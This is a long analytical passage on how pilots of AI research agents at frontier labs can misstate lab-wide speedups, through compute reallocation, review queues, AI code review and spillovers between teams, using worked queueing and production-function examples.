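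But compute can move between model classes without moving between teams. A team that could no longer use Astra might have kept all its chips and run its next experiments on another model. OpenAI mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for compute that they could not use under the new rules, which fits this explanation at least as well as a flow between teams. The account also doesn't compare teams that had agents with teams that didn't. The median researcher was using agents every day by then, so few teams may have been left to serve as controls.

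The 85% is not an estimate of how freely compute would flow from control teams to treated teams in a pilot, because the cause was different. In August, a rule forced chips out of one use, and other work absorbed them. In a pilot, the treated teams would have to win chips from teams that still want them and may defend their quotas.

The weeks before 7 August were also an unusual baseline. Most of the Astra-class RL compute between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, so some of the rise in other classes may have come from earlier work restarting.

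### What agents cost and what they displace

The cost of running agents has grown very quickly. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rises from near zero in February to about $150 in June. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median had passed $600 by mid-August and was $2,400 in October. That is about two doublings in two months, which matches the monthly doubling Emberson finds in recent data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

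Median spending per researcher is a poor guide to the lab's total bill. In August, the median was $600 a day and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The top tenth of researchers therefore contributed at least $700 to the daily average, and the next 40% contributed at least $240. So the average was at least $940 a day, more than 1.5 times the median.

The August figure of $600 a day is based on list prices, which normally include a margin on top of the cost of the chips, so Fortune (2026) was not quite right to describe it as computing costs. If chips accounted for 40% of the price, $2,400 of use would take $960 of compute. Some of that compute may not displace other work, because a company needs enough serving capacity for its busiest hours and its researchers' agents can use the spare capacity overnight. Some of the chips that serve models may also be poorly suited to training experiments.

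Other omissions make the bill too low. It covers running the agents but not the experiments they launch, and an agent that costs $50 to run could start a job that costs thousands. In a lab with a long queue, an experiment the agents displaced may also have been worth more to the lab than the market price of the chips it needed. An assessor should therefore ask for the chip-hours that agents used, the chip-hours of the jobs they started, and how much of each would otherwise have gone to experiments.

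Hours of agent activity are a poor substitute for spending figures. Agent activity at OpenAI rose from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 per researcher in October, so it nearly doubled while the median bill quadrupled. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median, but it suggests that an hour of agent time became much more expensive.

At list price, $2,400 a day per researcher comes to about $0.9 billion a year for every thousand researchers. That is just under 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on compute in 2026. The share of research compute could be considerably higher, because research gets only part of that $50 billion and the average researcher probably uses more than the median one. It could also be lower, because the list price includes a profit margin.

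OpenAI's agents probably used well under the 20% of research compute assumed in the allocation model, at least in October. But a share of 2% that doubled every month would pass 20% in under four months and 100% in under six, so growth at this pace can't last long. Still, a pilot's figure for agent compute may be several times too low by the time the whole lab has the tools.

Growth in compute could explain much of OpenAI's record number of experiments per experimenter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that pace, OpenAI would have had about nine times as much compute in August 2026 as in January 2025, when it began tracking experiments. If research kept the same share of that compute and the number of experimenters didn't change, each experimenter could have run nine times as many experiments of the same size without any help from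 agents.

The number of experiments can also rise because each one gets smaller, and agents might lead to this by making small tests easy to set up. To separate these explanations, a lab would need data on chip-hours per experiment and per experimenter for both treated and control teams.

### Whether the total grows in response to the tools

No frontier lab's compute is fixed over a year. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic would increase its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

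Most of that growth would probably have happened without the tools, and only the extra compute that a lab buys because of them can bring the lab-wide speedup closer to the pilot's gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relevant to a related dispute about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from added research compute.

A small extension of the Cobb-Douglas model shows how much this response matters. Suppose an uplift of *s* leads the lab to have *s*^η times the research compute it would otherwise have had. The lab-wide speedup is then

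*s*^(0.55 + 0.45η)

A lab with a fixed budget has an η of 0. With an uplift of four, a lab that doubles its research compute in response has an η of 0.5, and one that quadruples it has an η of 1. Tadepalli's argument for expanding research compute in proportion to uplift implies that η approaches 1 in the long run. Some of the resulting speedup would come from spending on chips.

Some evidence suggests that labs would pay for more compute. OpenAI reported a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A lab that acted on this preference would move money from salaries to chips, but it might spend that money on running agents, which would not shorten the queue for experiments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing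 is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth at the frontier.

Timing is the bigger problem when judging a short pilot. The large expansions Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 will add capacity over several years. A lab can get compute sooner if another company has spare chips. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year.

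One lab may be able to expand like this, but it is harder if every lab tries at once. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. If agents make every lab want more research compute, the labs will bid against one another, just as teams do inside a lab. There was still some room to grow at the end of 2025, when the two companies probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

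A lab may also use new chips to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and serving that demand takes compute. A lab's total compute could therefore double while its research teams get little of the increase. The most useful documents for an assessor are the research compute budget approved before the rollout and the current one, with the reasons for any change.

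### How well labour can replace compute

If the lab doesn't get enough extra chips, the speedup at full rollout depends on how much researchers can do without them. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the same 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The estimates were far apart, at about zero and 2.58.

Their method relies on prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a lab that minimises its costs will use more chips per researcher, and the size of that shift indicates how easily one can replace the other. An example with invented numbers shows how two ways of counting compute can lead to such different estimates.

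The estimate of σ depends on whether compute is measured in chips or in frontier-size experiments. Suppose the price of a chip falls by half relative to pay, and a lab responds by using four times as many chips per researcher. Measured in chips, σ is 2, and compute and labour look like good substitutes. But suppose frontier models also need four times as much compute as before. A frontier-size experiment then takes four times the chips at half the price, so it costs twice as much relative to pay. The lab still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is zero when compute is measured in experiments.

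Both estimates can fit the same historical data, so more data of the same kind would not show whether useful experiments have to get larger as models do.

Some evidence suggests that an idea's benefit can grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed in an Epoch AI essay on software progress, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. A lab that tested such an idea only in small runs would greatly underestimate its benefit in large ones, and might drop the idea if its benefit was close to zero in the small runs.

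The essay gives two reasons for caution about this result. The study's largest runs used about 10^18 operations, so the last figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and better training data may explain much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. According to the essay, the case for a compute bottleneck is suggestive but based on shaky evidence, and automated researchers could plausibly overcome the limit.

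Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues for optimism in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate, and better researchers can choose experiments that teach them more. The Transformer comparison offers some support, because the Transformer's advantage had already quadrupled between two very small runs, so a lab could have spotted the trend with a series of small tests.

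But not every improvement gives such an early signal. Davidson (2026) acknowledges in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some help little at small scale, or even do harm. He concedes that this counts against rapid progress on fixed compute, since some past efficiency gains came from making training runs bigger. But he thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would test this. Even if he is right, a lab could still need many large experiments to find its next improvement.

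Both sides can cite recent remarks by Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic staff clarified that this figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These remarks are compatible if labs need most of their research compute to find better algorithms, and comparatively little to train the final model. We can't infer σ from them, because an input can be very important whether or not labour can replace it.

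The 10^26 figure allows a rough estimate of how many frontier-sized experiments a lab could run. A million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s by the end of 2025. If Anthropic used a third of them for research, it could complete about forty runs of that size in a year, or about four hundred at a tenth of the size. A lab with several hundred researchers would still have to ration them.

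The two measures give very different results for OpenAI's week in August. The input to its RL research fell by about 2% in raw compute, but by 59% if only Astra-class runs counted as frontier-sized. The chips stayed in use, but we can't tell from OpenAI's allocation figures whether the replacement experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced.

For a whole lab, an elasticity of zero seems too pessimistic, because some teams build evaluations or fix infrastructure and need few large runs. The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 seems too optimistic for teams whose ideas have to work at full scale. Values between 0.5 and 1 are a reasonable working range, though this is a judgement. With an uplift of four and a fixed budget, they give a lab-wide speedup of 1.70 to 2.14. A lab could narrow the range by checking how it splits research chip-hours between small and large runs, and how often its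 past improvements first showed up in small ones.

| Finding | What it implies for the gap between trial and full rollout |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips moved between model classes within a week | Without quotas, treated teams could gain chips early in a pilot, so the measured gap may overstate the lab-wide speedup |
| OpenAI's figures don't show flows between teams | The size of the correction has to come from the lab's own job records |
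| The median researcher's agent bill rose from over $600 to $2,400 a day in about two months | Agents may take a much larger share of compute at full rollout than during the pilot, which lowers the lab-wide speedup |
| Experiments per researcher rose while compute also grew | A lab needs chip-hours per experimenter to separate the effect of agents from that of new chips |
| Labs' total compute grows several-fold a year | The lab-wide speedup moves closer to the pilot's gap only if the tools lead to extra research compute |
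| Estimates of σ run from about zero to 2.58 | A gap of 4.0 from a pilot where compute followed the work fits a lab-wide speedup anywhere from 1.0 to about 2.5 on a fixed budget |

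## Checking whether reviewers can keep up

More compute doesn't speed up a change that is waiting for review. Before a lab can use one team's result, other people usually have to review the code, evaluate its effect on the model, check that it is safe and merge it into the main training run. Each step has limited staff or slots, and work arrives at irregular times, so queues form even where the staff could easily handle the average load.

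### Why delay rises steeply near full capacity

Suppose four teams share a group of reviewers who can handle 10 changes a day, and the teams together send 6. Some changes will still have to wait, because they arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review than others. When a queue builds up, the reviewers can clear it only with their spare capacity. The less they have, the more likely the next bunch is to arrive before they have cleared the last one.

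The simplest model treats the reviewers as a single server, with random arrivals and random review times. The average time from submitting a change to the end of its review is then

average time to clear review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities in changes per day. At 6 changes a day, this is 1/(10 − 6), or 0.25 days. If one team gets agents and doubles its output from 1.5 to 3 changes a day, the total rises to 7.5 and the average time to 0.4 days. If all four teams double their output, 12 changes arrive each day and the formula no longer applies. The reviewers fall behind by 2 changes a day, and after 60 working days they have a backlog of 120.

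| Teams that have doubled their output | Changes sent per day | Load as a share of capacity | Average time to clear review | Changes merged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 60% | 0.25 days | 6 |
| One | 7.5 | 75% | 0.4 days | 7.5 |
| Two | 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| Three | 10.5 | 105% | backlog grows by 0.5 a day | 10 |
| Four | 12 | 120% | backlog grows by 2 a day | 10 |

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the first team adds a little over an hour to the wait, which people may not notice. The second adds most of a working day, and with the third the wait keeps growing. The exact delays depend on how irregular the work is. If every review took the same time, changes would wait half as long for their review to start. If agents submitted ten changes overnight, the wait would be longer. But making the work more regular would not let reviewers handle more than 10 changes a day.

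Comparing treated and control teams can't reveal any of this, because the extra delay affects both groups. With one team treated, every change takes 0.4 days to clear review, whoever wrote it. The treated team merges 3 changes a day and each control team merges 1.5, a ratio of 2. When three teams have agents, the reviewers are overloaded, but if they take changes in order of arrival, the ratio is still 2 because about 95% of each team's changes get through. After full rollout the lab merges 10 changes a day, up from 6, so the lab-wide speedup is 1.67, at least by this measure.

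That speedup can be at most the reviewers' capacity divided by their load before the rollout. If they were busy 60% of the time, the lab can merge at most 1.67 times as many changes, and if they were busy 80% of the time, at most 1.25 times as many. Very strong tools may expose this limit during the pilot. If the one treated team quadruples its output, the total rises to 10.5 changes a day and the backlog starts growing. The pilot is more misleading when the tools are moderately useful, because the reviewers can keep up until more teams get them.

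Main training runs take changes in batches, so the arithmetic is a little different. Suppose a lab can test 20 changes together before each run, and its teams propose 30 instead of the usual 15. Ten have to wait for the next run or be dropped. The lab still gains, because it fills five more places than usual and can pick the best 20 of the 30. But someone has to evaluate all 30 to find the best 20, so the queue may move to the evaluation team.

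### Trials with a fixed support staff

A similar problem arises in medical trials. Boutilier and colleagues model Keheala, the Kenyan tuberculosis programme with a limited number of supporters, as a queue. Patients who stop taking their medicine join the queue for a supporter and leave it when they resume, whether or not a supporter has reached them. The queue can never be longer than the number of patients enrolled.

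The paper's numerical example uses illustrative rates. Patients lapse at a rate of 0.4 a day and resume unaided at a rate of 0.35 a day. A supporter completes three contacts a day, and one in ten gets the patient back on the medicine, so immediate support adds 0.3 to the rate of resuming. If nobody ever had to wait for a supporter, the share of patients who have lapsed at any moment would be

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.35 + 0.3) = 0.38

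This is also the number of supporters the programme needs per patient, since each lapsed patient occupies one supporter. With at least that many, patients spend 62% of their time on the medicine, compared with 47% in the control group, a benefit of 15 percentage points. Five supporters are enough for about 13 patients. Enrolling more patients doesn't reduce the benefit per patient until that number is reached, after which doubling enrolment halves it. The threshold is less sharp in small trials, where several patients may lapse at once. With five supporters and ten treated patients, the benefit is already down to 14 points.

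A larger trial can therefore be less likely to detect that the programme works, contrary to what planners normally expect. Past the threshold, doubling the number of patients halves the effect but reduces random error by only about 30%. In one of the paper's scenarios, the planner starts from the pilot with five supporters and ten treated patients. A standard calculation calls for 35 treated patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the planner enrols 35 without hiring more supporters, the full trial has less statistical power than the pilot.

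Boutilier and colleagues recommend planning staff and patients together, using the square-root staffing rule from queueing theory:

supporters = 0.38 × patients + 0.5 × √patients

The first term covers the average load, and the second is a buffer for busy days. The paper's value of 0.5 is a choice, and a programme could shorten waits by using a larger number. In this scenario, the rule gives 16 supporters for 34 treated patients, which achieves the 80%.

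The square-root rule reduces the number of supporters and patients needed by much more when the pilot was overloaded. With five supporters for 25 treated patients, the pilot shows a benefit of only 7 points. A planner who takes that as the programme's true effect, and increases staff in proportion to patients, needs 28 supporters and 140 treated patients. The square-root rule needs 16 supporters and 33 treated patients, because better-supported patients benefit more, which makes the effect easier to detect.

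A lab benefits from the buffer growing more slowly than the load. Suppose a team with agents would have a change under review a quarter of the time if reviewers were always free. With the same 0.5, ten such teams need 5 reviewers, and forty need 14 rather than the 20 that proportional scaling would give. This saving depends on any reviewer being able to take any change. If only two people understand the training code, changes to it form a separate queue that needs its own buffer.

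Keheala's control patients never use a supporter, so the gap between the groups narrows as the programme becomes overloaded. An analyst who compared a small trial with a large one would see this narrowing. But when all the teams in a lab share the same reviewers, everyone can slow down without any change in the gap between teams with and without AI tools.

Overload can also make a useful programme look ineffective. Boutilier and colleagues describe a trial of support for heart attack survivors that found no effect on whether they took their medicine or returned to hospital. A later analysis found that limited capacity was one of the factors affecting when patients got help, and that those who got it quickly were more likely to resume their medicine. Boutilier and colleagues ask researchers to publish waiting times along with the effects they measure. This would be just as helpful for a lab's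 pilot, since the meaning of a measured speedup depends on how busy the reviewers were at the time.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company, from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

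The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

In the four-team example, a doubled load would produce a backlog that never clears. The company avoided one by shifting some review from people to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment.

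The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. So each reviewer did hardly any more careful reviewing, and most of the additional code got a lighter check. A lab that insisted on careful human review of every change would probably have seen a much smaller speedup from the same tools, unless it could free up reviewers' time.

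Waiting times fit this explanation. Among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests recovered better, but mainly because fewer of them received a substantive review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Some of that difference could arise because the pull requests the company labels as AI-written may involve more complex work.

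The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise. Reviewers may have been overloaded, forcing the company to accept a lighter check, or careful reviews may have been catching little that tests and AI reviewers would miss, in which case the company was right to drop them. The timing favours overload, since delays grew through 2025 and eased as human review became less common. But the flat revert rate suggests that the lighter check did no large, immediate harm. It is weak evidence about slower harm, because a revert requires someone to notice a problem and choose to undo the change. He et al. had no data on production incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

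The study's own method shows how a comparison can miss a shared queue. To isolate the effect of AI on a developer, the preferred analysis removes everything that affected all developers in a given month. This suits its purpose, but it also removes any review slowdown that affected everyone, and any relief everyone got when the company automated review. That analysis gives a speedup of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, compared with 2.09 in the raw figures. He and colleagues attribute the difference to company-wide trends, which could include better models as well as the changes to review. Which figure to quote depends on whether the reader wants to know about a developer or about the company.

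### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a much larger group: more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and measured the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone had a combined effect of 180% more commits, 50% more projects worked on per developer, and only 30% more software releases.

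The same decline appears within a single kind of tool. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of production functions that runs from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as checking and integrating the work. AI can do some of this work, but in the model its output is useless until a person has reviewed it. Fitting the model to the autocomplete results gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the effort at the next. This is separate from the elasticity between labour and compute. An elasticity this low means that more code is a poor substitute for checking it.

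The fitted model also implies a limit on the gains from faster coding. At each stage, a 1% increase in the previous stage's output initially raises output by about 0.75%, but this effect shrinks quickly as the supply grows. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, and releases, five stages later, by about 9%. Agents that work alongside developers have already exceeded that limit, with a 20% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the agents' stronger results to their help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, so the bottleneck moves to later stages as the tools improve.

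This is good evidence that something after the writing stage limits output, but it says less about reviewers in particular. The study doesn't measure how long reviews took. The obstacle could equally be testing, or deciding what to build, and a developer working alone has no reviewer to wait for. There are also explanations that don't involve a bottleneck:

- Agents write wordier code, which inflates the count of lines. This can't explain why pull requests rose more than releases.
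- Releases lag behind the code that goes into them. The effect on releases built up gradually, so it might have been larger after a year.
- Developers may put more into each release without releasing more often.
- The 30% includes nothing from agents that work alone, because they could not publish releases themselves and the study did not estimate an effect for them.

Developers might also adopt tools just as they start a busy period. To test this, the paper applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a 23% rise in commits. The effect of the AI agents is far larger, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of it.

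A count of merged changes may overstate a lab's progress even when reviewers keep up, because the lab can merge many more changes and still find that the next model is only slightly better. Similarly, the number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have had time to find them.

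### When AI does the reviewing

AI can review code too. If AI reviewers raise capacity in the four-team example from 10 changes a day to 16, the fully equipped lab can submit 12 changes a day with a wait of 1/(16 − 12) = 0.25 days, the same as before the rollout. It merges twice its earlier number of changes, as the pilot suggested. A 60% increase in capacity is enough to absorb a doubling of output because the wait depends on the difference between capacity and arrivals, and both rose by 6 changes a day.

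The lab could also let agents clear half the changes without human review. Six a day would then reach the human reviewers, who could handle them as quickly as before if they were no harder than average. These changes would probably be harder, though, since a sensible lab would give agents the easy ones.

The number of problems AI reviewers miss matters more than their speed or price, neither of which is much of an obstacle. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI reviewer they tested took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per pull request. Reviewing all 12 changes would cost about $36 a day, and the agents could work on them at the same time.

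To measure this, Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. An agent based on Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. At that pace, figures from July 2026 models may already understate what AI reviewers can do.

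The results were worse in conditions that resemble a lab's. On 800 tasks from two large private codebases at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In those tasks, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, and the rest required knowledge of the wider system. An agent's odds of finding the bug were also about 40% lower when a change was one standard deviation larger than average. This is a problem because AI-written changes tend to be large. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as AI use spread.

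People and agents also miss different things. In the benchmark, human reviewers were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at catching severe bugs. Together they would have found 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the best agent alone. If a lab dropped its human reviewers, the share of bugs that got through would rise from 17.9% to 28.1%. If it also doubled its output, with as many bugs per change as before, about three times as many bugs would get through. These estimates are rough, because half of the benchmark's bugs are ones that human reviewers had caught, which fixes the human success rate at 50% by design.

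The benchmark counts only known bugs, so it doesn't measure how much time people would waste on false alarms. That matters if AI comments go to a human reviewer who still has to approve the change. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. In such a case, AI review adds a check but doesn't shorten the queue, because review capacity rises only when the lab lets people do less of the reviewing.

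Frontier labs already seem to be accepting AI work that no person has read closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises that work, corrects its course and approves the output, but they could approve it without reading it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, placed the company at a stage of adoption where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions.

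Individual remarks don't show how common a practice is. Open-source AI projects offer broader evidence, although their rules may differ from a lab's. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer human comments per line still.

So final approval is the check that labs still clearly reserve for people, while reading every line is becoming optional. If that is right, ordinary code review may not limit a lab's speedup for long. The limit would then move to rarer, slower approvals, such as those for a large training run, the internal use of a new model or its public release. A safety team that needs two weeks for each candidate model can assess 26 a year, however fast agents write and review code. Agents could also shorten the assessment, but a lab might reasonably be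 slower to trust them with it, since the assessment is partly a check on the agents' own work.

A pilot also has to specify who gets the new tools. If only authors get agents, the pilot may overload reviewers who would have coped after full rollout, when they would have agents too. If the lab relaxes its review rules during the pilot, the measured speedup includes the effect of lighter review, which the lab would lose if it restored the old rules.

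Some human checks don't need to grow with output. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a sample of contributions and question the people responsible for them, without AI help, to see whether they understand the work. If staff fail to understand 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the lab produces 200 contributions a quarter or 2,000. If the failure rate is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Failed audits slow the lab down, because the team must pause development of that contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem.

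## Counting the gains that appear only when more teams have the tools

Queues for chips and reviewers can make a pilot look better than the full rollout will be. But a pilot may also show little or no gain from tools that would greatly speed up the whole lab, because the treated teams spend their time waiting for slower teams, or because their work also helps the control group. Some gains may come only after the lab has changed how it works.

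### Work that passes from team to team

Suppose a model improvement needs three teams in turn. The first develops the method, the second makes it run on thousands of chips, and the third tests it and merges it into the main training run. Each takes four weeks, so the improvement takes 12. AI tools halve the time of any team that has them.

With one team equipped, the job takes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weeks, which is 1.2 times as fast. With all three equipped, it takes 6 weeks and is twice as fast. Each team saves two weeks, which is a larger share of the job when other teams have already shortened it. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the unequipped teams as the part that can't speed up. Extrapolating linearly from the first team's gain gives a speedup of 1.6, well below the true 2.0.

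The first team will probably start on the next improvement while the other two finish. If all three teams move straight on to the next improvement when they finish, the lab completes one every four weeks. Equipping one team doesn't change that rate, because the other two still need four weeks each.

| Teams with tools | Weeks from start to finish | Speedup if the lab does one improvement at a time | Completion rate if all three teams stay busy |
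|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.0 | one every 4 weeks |
| One | 10 | 1.2 | one every 4 weeks |
| Two | 8 | 1.5 | one every 4 weeks |
| Three | 6 | 2.0 | one every 2 weeks |

The result of a pilot here depends on what the lab measures. If the lab counts finished improvements, the treated team looks no better than the others, with a measured ratio of 1.0. If it counts working time and leaves out waiting, the treated team is twice as fast. The whole lab will also be twice as fast at full rollout if the tools help the other teams equally, but they may not, because a lab may well start with the teams that the tools suit best. If the tools make the other two teams only 1.2 times as fast, the job takes 8.7 weeks at full rollout and the speedup is 1.4.

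Research is sequential when one team can't begin until another has finished, and parallel when teams can start and finish independently, for example when three teams look for separate improvements to the training data, the model's design and the training method. In the parallel case, doubling one team's output raises the total from three improvements to four, and a straight-line forecast correctly gives 2.0 if compute isn't a constraint. Most labs probably do both, with teams searching in parallel and then combining their results in one training run. To tell which applies to a project, an assessor can ask what would have happened if one team had finished two weeks earlier. If the next team would have started two weeks earlier, the saving was real, but if the work would have waited anyway, the saving has no value until the other teams speed up too.

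The success rates of linked steps can also multiply. In Michael Kremer's O-ring model, one bad component can ruin the whole product. Suppose each of the three teams does its part correctly 80% of the time, so about 51% of improvements work. If tools raise one team's rate to 95%, 61% of improvements work, which is 1.19 times as many. If tools raise all three teams' rates to 95%, 86% work, or 1.67 times as many. The third team's tools add more working improvements than the first team's did. But if agents lower one team's success rate from 80% to 60%, the lab loses a quarter of its working improvements, however well the other teams do.

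Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, and some tools may be worth adopting only as a bundle. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in AI research is unknown. But it is a good reason not to reject a tool just because one team gained little from using it for one step.

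### Benefits that reach teams without the tools

Suppose ten of a lab's forty teams get agents and double their output. They also repair shared code, improve the software that runs experiments, and post results that save others from repeating work. This raises the output of the other thirty teams, the control group, to 1.3 times its earlier level, so the measured ratio between the groups is 2.0 / 1.3, or 1.54. The lab's total output has risen by 48%, and nearly half of that gain came from teams without agents.

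The treated teams have already achieved a speedup of 2.0, which is more than the gap of 1.54. If they benefit from the shared work as much as the control teams do, their 2.0 is the product of a gain of 1.54 from their own agents and a shared gain of 1.3. The lab-wide speedup at full rollout depends on how much the shared gain grows. If the first ten teams have already made all the useful repairs, the shared gain stays at 1.3 and the lab-wide speedup is 2.0. If every further ten teams add as much as the first ten did, the shared gain reaches 2.2 and the lab-wide speedup is 3.4. For repairs, the lower figure is probably closer, because a lab only has to fix a slow system once. New findings might keep adding to the shared gain for longer, although forty teams will sometimes discover the same thing.

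Anthropic (2025) reported work of this kind in a study of its own staff, using data from August 2025, when its models were much weaker. About 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances, such as badly structured code, that people would normally have put off. Staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, including small tools and dashboards, would not have been done without it. Colleagues would benefit from such work if it went into shared systems, but Anthropic didn't measure who used it.

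Poor work can spread in the same way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote all of its code. The team's engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up that code until they automated most of the work. If control teams had shared the codebase, they might have had to do some of the cleanup, which would have slowed the lab while widening the measured gap.

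Agents can also free up the people everyone asks for help. Falling attendance at OpenAI's troubleshooting sessions is one sign of this. OpenAI also reports fewer new posts per day in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as it knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

The queue formula from the discussion of reviewers shows how control teams could gain. Suppose forty teams each send five requests a week to support staff who can handle 220. The average request takes about two hours to clear. If ten teams get agents and each sends only one request a week, the total drops from 200 to 160 and the average time falls to 40 minutes for everyone, including the control teams. At full rollout, the average is 13 minutes. The first ten teams account for about three quarters of the time saved per request, so an analyst who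 scaled up their benefit in proportion to the share of teams treated would overestimate the gain from full rollout.

OpenAI's evidence only suggests this. The account of agents' troubleshooting skill is anecdotal, and there is no control group. OpenAI's systems may have become more reliable for other reasons, or the larger supply of compute may have left researchers with fewer problems to ask about. Researchers may also have asked colleagues privately instead of posting. Even if agents answered the questions, the number of posts doesn't show how much time the support staff saved or whether researchers without agents got help sooner.

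At Anthropic, one employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said collaboration within their team had not changed. Some missed contact with colleagues, and a few worried about mentoring. A senior engineer who answers fewer questions has more time this month, but junior staff may learn less from experienced colleagues, and a three-month pilot would be unlikely to detect that loss.

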